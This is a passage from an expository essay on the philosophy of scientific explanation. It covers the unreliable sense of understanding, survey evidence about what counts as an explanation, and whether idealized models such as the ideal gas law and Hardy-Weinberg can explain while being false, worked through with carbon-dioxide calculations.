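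Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) replicated this effect in experiments with 385 students, and found that adding pictures of brain scans had no further influence. Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor (2016) found a similar effect in other sciences. Participants preferred biology explanations that contained irrelevant chemistry, for instance, and social science explanations that contained irrelevant psychology. Hopkins and her colleagues concluded that people like any reference to smaller parts or more basic processes. That can't fully account for the effect, because Fernandez-Duque's students found irrelevant neuroscience more appealing than irrelevant information from other prestigious hard sciences.

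The preference for explanations that describe smaller parts is understandable, because many good explanations do. A person who learns this may start to treat such details as a sign of quality without checking whether they help explain anything.

Scientists are also prone to bias in the explanations they think of first. Horne, Kobaş and Cimpian (2025), in *Historical and experimental evidence that inherent properties are overweighted*, studied the tendency to explain things by their intrinsic features and neglect context and relations. For example, the Aristotelian explanation is that stones fall because it is in their nature, whereas Newton's explanation depends on a relation between the stone and the Earth. They examined major changes of explanation in the history of Western science and found that the first explanations favoured inherent properties, while later ones more consistently included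 external factors.

Horne and colleagues found the same bias toward inherent properties in seven experiments with 1,673 adults and children, and in two more with 275 scientists from leading departments around the world. When the scientists explained unfamiliar phenomena, they gave inherent properties more weight than the now-established explanations do. Horne and colleagues trace the bias to limits on attention and memory, which restrict the hypotheses that people consider at first. These findings are not direct evidence about the feeling of understanding, but anyone who stops looking as soon as an explanation feels right is likely to stop at one of these early hypotheses. The historical part of the study is more encouraging, because it also shows scientists going on to consider other factors.

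### Trout's argument

The philosopher J. D. Trout thinks that the sense of understanding does real harm. *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (Trout, 2002) argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

Many cases in the history of science show that being convinced of an explanation isn't enough to make it true. Ptolemy was so sure that the Earth was at the centre of the universe that he saw no point in looking for any further reason why heavy things fall towards it. Copernicus, defending a much better theory, wrote that "the mind shudders" at the alternatives. Both men were thoroughly convinced, so we can't tell from the strength of their conviction which of them was right.

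Trout attributes much of the feeling to two biases. The first is *hindsight*. In 1972 Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, and some time after the trips asked them to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to outcomes they believed had happened, and lower ones to outcomes they believed had not. After three to six months, 84 per cent of participants showed this bias. People usually explain an event after it has happened, when they too know the outcome, and a story that ends in that outcome can easily make it look inevitable.

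Trout suggests a mischievous way to demonstrate this over lunch. Tell a colleague that, according to a famous experiment, people are more likely to help someone in trouble when there are many bystanders. The colleague will probably explain why this is obvious. Then admit that the experiment found the opposite. (He doubts that the method will catch on, because it is so rude.)

The second bias is *overconfidence*. Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people about the most frequent causes of death in the United States, and the odds that their answers were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been wrong about 1 per cent of the time, but they were wrong 27 per cent of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were still wrong 10 to 15 per cent of the time. Trout thinks the feeling of understanding is a similar kind of confidence, and that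 it is harmful because people who have it stop looking for other explanations.

This is good evidence that the feeling is a poor guide, but Trout goes too far when he denies that it even correlates with accuracy. In the experiment he cites, people who gave longer odds were right more often, 85 to 90 per cent of the time rather than 73. Their confidence was badly inflated but still informative. The participants were also answering questions of fact, not explaining anything. Trout sees no reason to think that explanations are different. Rozenblit and Keil's results suggest that they are, but the difference helps his case, because people seem to judge their understanding of how things work even less reliably than some other kinds of knowledge.

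Trout argues that people can understand something without feeling that they do, and points out that they learn a great deal without noticing it. In one group of experiments, people heard lists of words over several days, and later recognized the words faster and more accurately if they heard them in the same voices. They had learned details of the voices while they thought they were only learning words. Trout counts this as a kind of understanding, but it doesn't seem to be an understanding of *why* anything happens, so someone who thinks the feeling is necessary could dismiss the example. His example of flight is more convincing. Someone may know Bernoulli's principle, the weight of a plane and the area of its wings, and be able to apply the principle, without ever feeling that it all makes sense.

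Trout argues that an explanation is good because it is at least approximately true and helps scientists find more accurate theories, not because it produces a feeling of understanding.

De Regt accepts that a feeling can't be the standard, but he doesn't think this is a reason to stop tying explanation to understanding. For him, understanding depends on skill with a theory. A physicist may use the kinetic theory skilfully without any particular feeling, while an alchemist may have a very strong feeling of understanding and be unable to predict what will happen in his furnace. Braverman and colleagues likewise asked about people coming to understand how or why something happened, and explicitly contrasted this with an "affect-laden feeling".

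This reply works, and it is consistent with Trout's claim that understanding must consist in something other than the subjective sense of it. But it makes understanding harder to recognize, because people can no longer determine by introspection whether they have it. Rozenblit and Keil's participants sincerely believed they understood how the lock worked, and they discovered they were wrong only when they had to write out an explanation.

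### What surveys can settle

Surveys about what counts as an explanation are most useful against philosophers who claim that everybody agrees with them. If the argument against psychologism depends on the premise that a simulation nobody can follow is obviously an explanation, it matters that hundreds of people, some of them scientists, were reluctant to call it one. Philosophers can still defend the premise, but they need an argument for it. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo add that even if such surveys reveal only biases, philosophers probably start from the same biases and should know about them.

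A survey can't show that its respondents are right. Most of Weisberg's participants found explanations better when they contained irrelevant neuroscience, but nobody concludes that it improves them. It is therefore unclear why people's judgments about simulations should tell us what an explanation is. One answer is that Weisberg had an independent standard, because the extra sentences added nothing to the reasoning and experts weren't impressed by them. There is no agreed standard for the simulation, and Waskan's scientists gave much the same verdict as his laypeople, which makes a beginner's mistake less likely. But scientists are experts on gamma-ray bursts, not on what explanation is, and they may share the mistake.

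These surveys also give no basis for choosing between psychologism and the ontic conception, because the participants judged texts, simulations and speeches and did not have to consider whether a mechanism is itself an explanation.

*Experimental philosophy of science*, a paper forthcoming in the journal *Philosophy of Science*, makes a more general criticism. Surveys of scientific concepts nearly always ask which things fall under the concept, but scientists also use concepts to direct attention, frame questions and borrow methods. For example, researchers who study disinformation have taken models from the study of viruses. Asking them whether a false rumour is a virus would be a poor way to evaluate this use of the concept. The paper recommends giving people a task and checking how a concept changes their performance. In a 2010 experiment by Lombrozo, people who thought about a simple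 system in terms of its functions then judged causes differently from people who thought about its mechanisms.

Researchers could study the unintelligible simulation in the same way. They could give one group of engineers a simulation that predicts a machine's faults perfectly but that the engineers can't understand, and give another group a less accurate model that they can. Both groups would then try to repair a fault that was new to them. If the first group did as well as the second, it would be hard to say what they were missing. If they could predict every breakdown but didn't know which part to change, that would show why people might want to reserve the word "explanation" for something they can understand.

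## Why truth seems required, and the challenge from idealization

Most philosophers have thought that an explanation has to be true. Everyday speech seems to support them. If someone says that Jones died because the butler hit him with an axe, and the butler turns out to be innocent, then what they said is false. In an answer on the AskPhilosophers website, the philosopher of science Marc Lange (2008) points out that one event can cause another only if both happened, so smoking can't have given Jones lung cancer if Jones never smoked.

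In general, "E because C" entails both C and E, so it sounds contradictory to say that the house burned down because of faulty wiring but the wiring wasn't faulty. Doyle, Egan and colleagues discuss that sentence in *Non-Factive Understanding* and allow that the rule may hold for everyday explanations. They doubt that it holds in science, and cite Braverman and colleagues' survey as a sign that scientists use such words differently. But that survey had too few ratings from people with science training to show this, and it didn't ask about "because". Also, an engineer who says that a bridge fell because a bolt sheared will surely take it back if someone finds the bolt intact.

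But the rule covers less than Hempel and Oppenheim wanted. If a physicist says that the pressure in a can rose because the gas got hotter, she is committed to the gas having got hotter, but not obviously to every assumption she would use to calculate the rise. Hempel and Oppenheim required all the sentences of the explanans to be true, so they needed a further argument.

Hempel and Oppenheim argued that if strong evidence were enough for a correct explanation, an account could stop being one when new evidence came in. Niiniluoto (2018) says in *Explanation by Idealized Theories* that the truth requirement makes being an explanation a permanent property of an argument.

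Phlogiston is the usual example. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that things burn by giving off this substance, whereas Antoine Lavoisier thought that they combine with oxygen. According to *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Philip Kitcher grants that at first neither theory clearly fitted the observations better, but argues that the phlogiston theories couldn't account for new evidence from the 1780s. If evidential support were enough for explanation, phlogiston would have explained burning until about then and stopped explaining it afterwards, although burning itself presumably didn't change. It is much more natural to say that phlogiston never explained burning, because there is no phlogiston.

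This is a good argument against a standard that changes with the evidence. But it doesn't show that the standard has to be strict truth, because how close a theory is to the truth doesn't change with the evidence either.

### What a false theory would explain

People sometimes say that a false theory explains something. A detective might say that the butler theory explains the axe but not the locked door, while the gardener theory explains both. She can say this before she knows who did it, and at least one of the theories must be false if there was only one killer. Lange suggests that such remarks are really conditional, so the detective means that if the butler did it, that explains the axe.

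Niiniluoto calls an argument that would explain something if it were true a *potential explanation*. Scientists need this notion because they often count it in favour of a theory that it would explain what they have observed, and they couldn't do this if they first had to know that the theory was true. Phlogiston theory, for example, potentially explains burning. If air could hold only so much phlogiston, that would be why a candle in a sealed jar goes out. Someone who thinks that explanations must be true can accept that false theories offer potential explanations.

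Idealized models can't be treated in the same way. If the molecules of a gas were points that never affected one another, the gas would obey the ideal gas law exactly. But that gas is imaginary, and the question was why the real gas in the can has the pressure it has. The detective was also choosing between theories that might be true, whereas we already know that molecules aren't points. Lange says that an idealized theory may explain something although it is strictly false, if it is a good enough model. He ends by asking what an explanatory model has to be, if it doesn't have to be true.

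### Three claims that conflict

The following claims are all plausible, but they can't all be true:

1. Some of the best scientific explanations contain idealizations.
2. Idealizations are false.
3. Every part of an explanation must be true.

If idealized explanations were not among the best, science would have very few good ones. Physicists assume frictionless planes, economists assume fully rational agents, and population geneticists assume infinite populations. Some philosophers keep a truth requirement by reinterpreting idealizations, or by requiring only that the central claims be true. Others deny that every part of an explanation must be true.

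To make that denial interesting, they have to show more than that people can learn something from a falsehood. Copernicus thought that the planets moved in circles, and he still understood their motions better than Ptolemy had. But Kepler, who knew that the orbits were ellipses, understood them better again, so a defender of truth can treat the circles as a step on the way. Doyle and colleagues therefore define *non-factivism* about understanding by three conditions. For some proposition p and some phenomenon x:

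- p is false;
- p provides understanding of x; and
- nobody would understand x better by dropping p or by replacing it with something more accurate.

### Carbon dioxide in two containers

Their example is the ideal gas law, PV = NkT. Here P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the absolute temperature and k a constant. Physicists can derive the law from the behaviour of the molecules in four steps:

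1. Add up all the states the gas could be in, giving each state of energy E a weight of e^(−E/kT). The total is the *partition function*, Z.
2. Assume that the molecules don't affect one another. The energy of the gas is then the sum of the energies of the single molecules, and Z splits into N equal factors, one for each molecule. (It also has to be divided by N!, because swapping two identical molecules doesn't produce a new state.)
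3. A molecule that meets no obstacles can be anywhere in the container, so each factor is proportional to V. This gives Z = Vᴺ f(T)ᴺ / N!, where f(T) doesn't depend on the volume.
4. The pressure is kT times the rate at which ln Z changes with volume. The only part of ln Z that depends on volume is N ln V, so P = NkT / V.

The derivation can't get past step 2 without the false assumption. Doyle and colleagues add that the assumption conflicts with the rest of the theory, since molecules that never affected one another couldn't reach the equilibrium that gives a gas a definite temperature and pressure.

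The law itself doesn't mention molecules, so it can be nearly true of a gas although the assumption behind it is false. How nearly depends on how much room the gas has. The van der Waals equation is more accurate, because it includes a constant b for the size of the molecules and a constant a for the attraction between them. For one mole of gas it is

P = RT / (V − b) − a / V²,

where R is the gas constant. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.64 bar L²/mol² and b is about 0.0427 L/mol. At 300 kelvin, RT is about 24.94 litre-bars per mole, which gives these pressures:

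| | In 24.6 litres | In 1 litre |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas law | 1.014 bar | 24.9 bar |
| Van der Waals equation | 1.010 bar | 22.4 bar |
| Ideal figure too high by | 0.4 per cent | 11 per cent |

In the large container, few people would care about the error. In the small one, it would matter to someone filling gas cylinders. Yet the assumption that the molecules are points is false in both, and equally false, because squeezing the gas into a litre doesn't change the size of its molecules. If every part of an explanation must be true, the ideal gas model explains neither pressure. If it explains the pressure in the large container and does worse in the small one, the difference must come from something other than the truth of the assumption. (The van der Waals equation doesn't remove the problem, because its derivation replaces the complicated pulls between molecules with an average one.)

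It is harder to show that nothing more accurate would give a better understanding. Physicists can also derive the ideal gas law from the *virial expansion*, which for one mole is

PV / RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + ...

B represents interactions between pairs of molecules, C interactions between triplets, and so on. When V is large, all these terms are tiny, which leaves the ideal gas law. This derivation allows for interactions between molecules and shows why they make so little difference.

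Doyle and colleagues reply that the exact law follows only if the volume and the number of molecules go to infinity, which is another idealization. This reply seems weak, because the law doesn't hold exactly for carbon dioxide. To explain why the pressure in the large container is within half a per cent of the ideal figure, we need only the fact that B/V there is about −0.004.

Their better reply is that the simpler derivation has merits of its own. It is easier to follow, makes it obvious that the interactions don't matter, and has helped physicists build new models. For example, if we treat liquid helium as a gas of non-interacting particles, the theory predicts that it will enter a new state at 3.3 kelvin. It actually becomes a superfluid at 2.17 kelvin. The assumption is not even nearly true of a liquid, yet it correctly implies that there is a transition, which Doyle and colleagues say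 a more realistic starting point does not. So a wildly false assumption can help people find things out. Whether it also helps *explain* what they find depends on what an explanation needs instead of truth.

### True enough for what?

Catherine Elgin calls falsehoods that contribute to understanding *felicitous falsehoods*. According to Rice's *Understanding Realism* (2021), Elgin thinks they work by *exemplification*, which means that they have a feature and also refer to it. A paint card, for example, exemplifies a shade of green because it is that shade and the shop uses it to stand for that shade. Similarly, pressure depends on temperature and volume in an ideal gas as it does in most real gases, and leaving out the forces between molecules makes this relationship easier to see.

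Elgin accepts a falsehood only if it is *true enough*, so that people can safely neglect its divergence from the truth. Whether they can depends on the role it plays. Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, illustrates this with the same gas. The assumption of point particles is true enough as a device for obtaining the ideal gas law, but it would not be as the central claim of a theory about what gases consist of. This standard also seems to exclude phlogiston, which chemists put forward as a real substance and not as a simplification.

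Elgin also requires the whole account to be in *reflective equilibrium*, which roughly means that people have adjusted their beliefs, methods and standards until these support one another. Potochnik rejects this requirement because scientists often use models whose idealizations contradict one another. She thinks that whether a falsehood is acceptable depends on both its role in a model and what the model's users want to understand.

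In her 2017 book, *Idealization and the Aims of Science*, Potochnik argued that scientists mostly want to understand *causal patterns*. These are regularities in how some features of a system would change if others did, and they may have a limited range and exceptions. On her view, to understand a phenomenon, someone has to grasp a causal pattern that the phenomenon fits and that interests them. For example, when a can of hairspray heats up in a parked car, the rising pressure fits the pattern in the ideal gas law. The heating also fits the pattern of the greenhouse effect, since visible light gets in through the windows more easily than infrared radiation gets out. Which pattern gives someone understanding depends on whether they are wondering about the pressure in the can or the heat in the car.

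This allows idealizations to misrepresent even factors that make a difference to the outcome. Biologists who assume an infinite population ignore *genetic drift*, the effect of chance on which genes spread. Potochnik thinks they may do this to explain what natural selection contributed to a trait, even if drift also influenced it. The assumption is useless for finding out what drift contributed.

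Her standard gives sensible results for the litre of carbon dioxide. If someone asks why the pressure rose more than twentyfold when the gas went from the large container to the small one, the ideal gas law gives a good answer, which is that the volume fell by a factor of 24.6. But if they ask why the pressure is 22.4 bar rather than 24.9, the model leaves out what explains the difference.

On this view, the questioner's interests can't make a bad explanation good, because the phenomenon has to fit the pattern. Being interested in astrology, for example, doesn't make a horoscope's predictions come true. Potochnik therefore still relies on one truth, that the gas fits the pattern, and she accepts this. In *Truth and reality* (Potochnik 2022) she defends a form of scientific realism on which scientists know about causal patterns even though their theories aren't true. Her dispute with people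 who keep the truth requirement is therefore narrower than it sounds. Both sides can agree about which facts a scientist learns from the ideal gas model, but disagree about whether its false assumption is part of what explains the pressure.

### Idealizations that cannot be removed

Scientists could in principle do without the simplifications in most of these examples, but Robert Batterman has argued that some idealizations are essential. A standard example is boiling, which statistical mechanics represents as a sharp break in how a quantity derived from the partition function varies with temperature. For a finite number of molecules, the partition function varies smoothly, so there is no sharp break. A break appears only if the number of molecules is infinite, but a litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵.

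The philosopher John Norton denies that taking such a limit is an idealization, and one could also say that real boiling is just an extremely steep change. But if physicists need the infinite system to explain boiling, they can't regard it as a temporary shortcut.

In 2014 Batterman and Collin Rice argued that models can explain even though they misrepresent the causes at work. In their view, a demonstration that the details these models get wrong don't matter separates them from bad explanations. Very different fluids flow in similar ways, for example, so a crude model may explain the flow if physicists can show why it and the real fluids all behave alike on a large scale.

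Rice's later work applies the point to other sciences, and his main example is the Hardy-Weinberg model in population genetics. It assumes an infinite population that mates at random, with no selection, mutation or migration, and with no overlap between generations. Suppose that a gene comes in two versions, A₁ and A₂, with frequencies p and q. After one round of mating, the proportions of the three possible pairs are

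p² (A₁A₁), 2pq (A₁A₂) and q² (A₂A₂).

If p is 0.7 and q is 0.3, these are 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09. All the genes in the first group and half of those in the second are A₁, so its frequency in the new generation is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70, the same as before. It will stay the same in later generations too.

No real population meets these assumptions, which misrepresent things that biologists know to be important. But the model solved a serious problem for Darwin's followers. They had believed that offspring blend their parents' traits, which would shrink variation with every generation and soon leave natural selection with nothing to act on. The model shows how variation can last when genes don't blend.

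Rice doubts that Elgin can account for this, because no real population has the pattern that the model would have to exemplify. Elgin answers that geneticists need a baseline. To judge how much migration matters, they have to know what would happen without it. Their views seem closer than Rice suggests, since both rely on the same true conditional about what gene frequencies would do if nothing disturbed them.

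Elgin and Rice do disagree about understanding. Elgin thinks idealization shows that understanding doesn't require truth, whereas Rice thinks it shows only that *models* needn't be true. For Rice, someone understands a phenomenon if they correctly grasp how it would or wouldn't change under various conditions, and can fit this into a larger body of mostly true beliefs about it. He doesn't specify what percentage must be true, but he counts errors about important matters more heavily than errors about trivial ones. A geneticist who models a population as infinite passes this test, because she uses the model to reach true conclusions about real populations and doesn't believe they are infinite. A chemist who believed that burning things release phlogiston fails it, because he was wrong about the main thing he was trying to understand.

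Rice's view relies heavily on scientists' ability to draw the right conclusions from a false model. The Hardy-Weinberg model implies that variation lasts, but it also implies that nothing ever evolves. Geneticists believe the first conclusion and not the second because of other things they know. Rice accepts that a model can't provide understanding by itself, so on his account the quality of an explanation depends heavily on what its users know.

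### Usefulness in place of truth

Phlogiston theory can be judged much more favourably. De Regt argued in 2015 that a theory's intelligibility, not its truth, matters most for understanding. But astrologers find astrology intelligible, so he needed another way to exclude it. In *How false theories can yield genuine understanding* (de Regt and Gijsbers 2017), he and Victor Gijsbers proposed replacing the truth requirement with one of *effectiveness*. According to Gurova (2021), in *The Uses of Truth*, they define this as a tendency to produce useful scientific results, such as correct predictions, successful practical applications and fruitful research ideas.

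Phlogiston theory was effective, unlike astrology or the theory that angels push the planets. Chemists used it to account for combustion, for how metals turn to powder when heated, and for how to turn the powder back into metal. It also inspired experiments that led Henry Cavendish to isolate hydrogen in 1766 and Joseph Priestley to isolate oxygen in 1774. De Regt and Gijsbers conclude that it gave chemists genuine understanding even though it was false.

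Suppose someone claims that angels push the planets along exactly the ellipses that Kepler described. This theory predicts the positions of the planets as well as Kepler's laws do, but the angels explain nothing. De Regt and Gijsbers could reply that the angels don't contribute to the predictions, since we can delete them without losing any. But then effectiveness would have to apply to each part of a theory, and phlogiston theory does less well on that test. Much of its success came from treating burning and the powdering of metals as the same kind of process, and the recovery of the metal as its reverse. Those claims are true, so someone who thinks explanations must be true can say that the chemists' understanding came from them.

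Gurova points out that Kareem Khalifa, who wants to keep a connection between understanding and truth, also uses the word "effectiveness". He requires acceptable idealizations to lead to new predictions, answer why-questions and help people control things, which is similar to what de Regt and Gijsbers require. She argues that both sets of requirements come down to what people can infer from a theory, and that it is hard to keep making successful inferences from premises that are all false. This suggests that an effective theory will usually have some truth in it, but it doesn't refute de Regt and Gijsbers, who never said that truth was irrelevant to success.

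### When nobody knows which parts are false

All these views assume that scientists can tell which parts of an explanation are idealizations. Everyone agrees which parts of the ideal gas model are idealizations, but Taylor (2023), in *Afactivism about understanding cognition*, argues that there is no such agreement in cognitive science. Bayesian models of the mind, for example, treat perception and reasoning as calculations with probabilities. Most researchers accept that these models leave out or simplify the mechanisms. But the models also assume that the mind represents degrees of belief, and philosophers disagree about whether these representations are real or convenient idealizations.

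Taylor concludes that we can't currently use cognitive science to show whether understanding requires truth. He therefore proposes *afactivism*, the view that an explanation in cognitive science provides understanding if and only if people accept it, whether or not it is true. He intends this view to hold only until researchers agree about what is idealized, and he doesn't extend it to fields such as thermodynamics.

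The definition of "accept" has to exclude bad explanations. Following van Fraassen, Taylor says that to accept an explanation is to commit to a research programme built on it, which doesn't require believing it. Acceptance has to be rational and serve a purpose, such as making better predictions or controlling some system, and nobody may accept contradictory claims for the same purpose. Accepting an explanation also draws on skills that a scientific community teaches and assesses. So phrenologists, who read people's characters from the bumps on their skulls, didn't gain understanding just by being convinced. If phrenology was no use for predicting how people behaved, it wasn't rational to accept it for that purpose.

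But Taylor's argument doesn't support his conclusion. A doctor who can't yet tell whether a patient's infection is bacterial shouldn't infer that it doesn't matter. Similarly, not knowing which parts of a Bayesian model are true doesn't make their truth irrelevant to what we understand. Taylor replies that he isn't calling the other views incorrect, only saying that nobody can establish them yet. That would be a good reason to suspend judgement about whether Bayesian models give us understanding, but afactivism implies that they already do, so long as psychologists have good practical reasons to accept them.

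## Ways to keep the truth requirement

Everyone agrees about which of the ideal gas model's assumptions are false, so the model doesn't raise Taylor's problem and is a good test for philosophers who want to keep a truth requirement. A physicist who uses the model to explain the pressure of some carbon dioxide assumes that the molecules are points, and these philosophers have to say what role that false assumption plays in a good explanation.

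### Flagging what makes no difference

Michael Strevens holds that to explain an event is to cite the causes that made a difference to it. *The Truth About Better Understanding?* (Ross 2021) repeats Strevens's example of a baseball that smashes a window while the players shout. The shouts also shake the molecules in the glass, but the window would have smashed without the shouts, so only the ball belongs in the explanation.

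In a thin gas, the size of the molecules has some effect on the pressure, but the pressure would be practically the same without it. Strevens thinks that physicists who set the size to zero are indicating, truly, that it makes no difference, rather than describing the molecules. Ross quotes his claim that an idealized explanation "correctly represents certain actual factors as not making a difference". Strevens even thinks that this makes it better than a fully accurate explanation, which would mention the size as if it mattered.

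This fits the example of the two containers of carbon dioxide, whose molecules are equally far from being points. According to the van der Waals equation, the size of the molecules raises the pressure by about 0.2 per cent in the 24.6-litre container and by 4.5 per cent in the one-litre container. A physicist who wants the pressure to the nearest per cent can correctly say that molecular size is irrelevant in the large container, but not in the small one.

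The view also implies, plausibly, that a model that is accurate by coincidence can give a bad explanation. Suppose we heat the litre of carbon dioxide to 1,025 kelvin. By the same equation, the size of the molecules now raises the pressure by 3.8 bar and the attraction between them lowers it by 3.6 bar, so the ideal gas law gives 85.2 bar, only 0.2 bar too low. (In real carbon dioxide the two effects cancel at a lower temperature.) Size and attraction both matter here, so a physicist who flags each of them as irrelevant explains the pressure badly, even though the predicted value is nearly right.

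Strevens has more trouble when scientists ignore a factor that they know made a difference. In Potochnik's example, biologists assume an infinite population to study natural selection, but they may know that chance also influenced the trait. If they do, they can't correctly flag chance as irrelevant. Strevens could say that they are explaining something narrower, such as what selection contributed, but that changes the explanandum.

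### Leaving the falsehood out

In 2021 Christopher Pincock proposed that an explanation consists entirely of true propositions. Scientists might use idealizations for other purposes, for example to interpret a model's equations or to specify what is to be explained. On this view, a physicist uses the claim that molecules are points, but that claim isn't part of the explanation of a gas's pressure.

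Without some further test, this would excuse any falsehood. Spagnesi quotes Pincock's test in *Truth, Understanding, and Normativity in Scientific Models*. Each idealization has to be *partially true*, so that there is "a wholly true derivation" of the same generalization from the underlying truths. Pincock takes the idea of partial truth from Stephen Yablo. A false statement is partially true if it entails a truth about part of the same subject.

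For example, "the molecules have no volume" entails "the molecules fill less than a thousandth of the container". This is true in the large container, where they fill about 0.04 per cent of the space. Together with a similar claim about the forces, it is enough to show that the pressure must be close to the ideal figure. In the small container, the molecules fill about 1 per cent of the space. The pressure there is not close to the ideal figure, so no truth of this kind could show that it is.

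The test is fairly easy to pass. "Burning wood gives off phlogiston into the air" entails that something passes between the wood and the air, which is true. Pincock can accept this, since only the true part would count as explaining anything. He also allows that scientists may not yet have the wholly true derivation. Spagnesi's example is the Hardy-Weinberg model, which we may have no way to derive without assuming an infinite population. So scientists may sometimes be unable to tell whether a model explains, but any truth requirement has this risk.

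Insa Lawler makes a similar proposal about understanding. She separates the process of gaining understanding from its content, and holds that falsehoods belong only to the process, where they help scientists extract true information. The physicist uses the assumption that molecules are points to reach the ideal gas law, and then understands that the pressure of *this* carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to its temperature, which is true and doesn't mention points.

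Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, is sympathetic but thinks we need a theory of explanation to decide what is part of one. This matters for the gas, because a natural explanation of why its pressure is nearly proportional to its temperature is that the molecules hardly interfere with one another. The point-particle assumption exaggerates that answer, so it isn't obvious that the assumption belongs only to the process. Saatsi also thinks Lawler asks too much when she says that people whose account of a phenomenon turns out to contain false propositions only seemed to understand it. Newton's account of the tides contained several, but it would be odd to say that he didn't understand the tides at all.

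### Approximate truth, and replies to Elgin

*Quasi-factivism* allows an explanation to be only approximately true, or true only in its central claims. Kareem Khalifa defended a version of it in 2017. According to Potochnik's *Abandoning Veritism*, Khalifa holds that understanding something requires believing an approximately true explanation of it, and that idealizations only help people reach that belief. *Veritism refuted?* (Nawar 2019) quotes Moti Mizrahi's similar suggestion that the ideal gas law gives "a partial, true story" about certain gases in certain conditions. Mizrahi adds that the law doesn't include the claim that gas particles are points.

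This works for the law, but Ross doubts that it works for idealizations in general. Philosophers have repeatedly failed to say precisely what approximate truth is. Snell's law, about how light bends as it passes from one material to another, holds less than half the time, and no finite population is approximately infinite. The claim that molecules are points has the same problem, because nothing with a size has approximately no size. The claim that the molecules fill none of the container is approximately true, but it is different from the claim that they are points.

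Nawar uses this difference to answer Elgin, who thinks science can't do without certain falsehoods. He suggests replacing "gas molecules have no dimensions" with a truth such as "gas molecules do have dimensions, but in these conditions they are irrelevant". A student who realizes that the original claim is an idealization surely understands gases better than one who takes it literally. So Nawar argues that for every useful falsehood there is a more useful truth. He adds that chemists often call the ideal gas law a limiting law, meaning one that becomes exact as the pressure approaches zero.

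Elgin, drawing on Grice's maxims of conversation, objects that such qualifications can mislead. If we say that the law applies only to thin gases, people may conclude that they can learn nothing from it about other gases. If we give them the virial expansion, they may think that every term in it matters. Nawar replies that the speaker can add that the law is a good rule of thumb for other gases. In any case, a misleading remark makes an explanation harder to communicate, but it doesn't change what someone who already grasps the explanation understands.

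That reply is convincing, but the true replacement can't do everything the falsehood does. A physicist can't put "the dimensions are irrelevant" into the partition function, and still has to calculate as if the molecules were points to derive the law the easy way. Nawar's separate answer to this follows L. Jonathan Cohen in distinguishing believing a claim from *accepting* it, which means using it as a premise for some purpose. A defender of the truth requirement can object to false beliefs and still let physicists accept a falsehood that helps them reach true ones.

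Elgin also argues from cases where people don't know that what they believe is false. An eight-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes has a better grasp of evolution than one who thinks they descended from butterflies. Yet by Elgin's account the first child is wrong too, because humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that wasn't strictly an ape. The child believes the claim, so defenders of the truth requirement can't say that she merely accepts it. Ross answers that people can recover true beliefs from partly inaccurate ones even if they don't know about the inaccuracy. The child can correctly conclude, for example, that humans are more closely related to chimpanzees than to butterflies. On this strict form of factivism, her understanding consists only of such truths, and she has more of them than the other child.

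### Merely convenient

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, ask whether the falsehood in an idealization has any *epistemic value* because of the understanding it provides, or is merely convenient. Khalifa had co-written *Non-Factive Understanding*, the paper by Doyle and colleagues that uses the ideal gas law against factivism, but he now rejects its assumption that easier calculation has epistemic value. Sullivan and Khalifa argue in three steps:

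1. The idealization makes a calculation easier or some feature more noticeable.
2. Scientists could learn everything it teaches them from a more accurate account, with more effort.
3. Only those parts of the idealization that approximate the accurate account contribute to what they learn.

The virial expansion is the accurate account of the gas. If its terms for the interactions between molecules had not been tiny, the idealization would have misled physicists about those interactions. So whatever physicists learn from the idealization comes from its agreement with the accurate account, and the only advantage of its falsity is that it saves work.

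Sullivan and Khalifa make the same argument about a theorem in economics. In 1958 Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that in a perfect market, with no taxes and fully rational traders, the value of a firm doesn't depend on how much of its funding is debt. The values of real firms do depend on this, and economists learn which features of real markets matter by comparing those markets with the perfect one. But Sullivan and Khalifa point out that statistical studies of real firms have shown the same dependence without assuming a perfect market. They describe such studies as free of idealizations, which is a bit optimistic, because regressions usually involve simplifying assumptions too.

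Sullivan and Khalifa reply to the objection that a falsehood has epistemic value if people wouldn't have learned some truth without it. They imagine a tribe whose members can't see that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases until they're told that gas particles are sentient beings who have banished Einstein. By that standard, this silly story would have epistemic value. They prefer the rule that accepting a claim has such value if the claim is approximately true and leads to other valuable truths.

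The story about Einstein is silly, but their rule makes approximate truth part of the test from the start. Scientific instruments such as microscopes help people find things out, though they are neither true nor false. If accepting a false assumption helps in the same way, it is hard to see why its falsity should disqualify it. The story is a bad instrument because it would mislead the tribe about nearly everything else.

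Their argument also depends on the second step, which fails if some idealizations are essential, as Batterman thinks they are for boiling, or if the accurate account is too complicated for any human to learn from. Sullivan and Khalifa reply that people who raise the latter objection confuse understanding a model with understanding the phenomenon. A model may be almost unreadable and still contain all the information. They concede that scientists may have to find a model readable before they can understand anything with it, but deny that readability is itself an epistemic good.

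### Right about dependence, wrong about things

In the 2024 preprint *Explanation, Truth and Structural Realism*, Woodward argues that an explanation must be at least nearly right about how the explanandum depends on other factors, and about the values of those factors. He thinks it matters much less whether the explanation is right about ontology, meaning what the things involved are.

Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, thought light was a disturbance in a mechanical ether. There is no ether, so they were wrong about what they were manipulating. But many of their claims about how reflection, refraction and interference depend on other variables were correct within their range. J. J. Thomson likewise had the wrong picture of the electron but still discovered how it responds to electric and magnetic fields. Woodward thinks practically every theory we have is only a good approximation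 within some range. If explanations had to be strictly true, science would have almost none.

He treats many wildly unrealistic models the same way. One represents a fluid as particles that hop around a flat grid of hexagons and interact only with their nearest neighbours. Real fluids are not like that, but the model correctly captures some of what their flow depends on.

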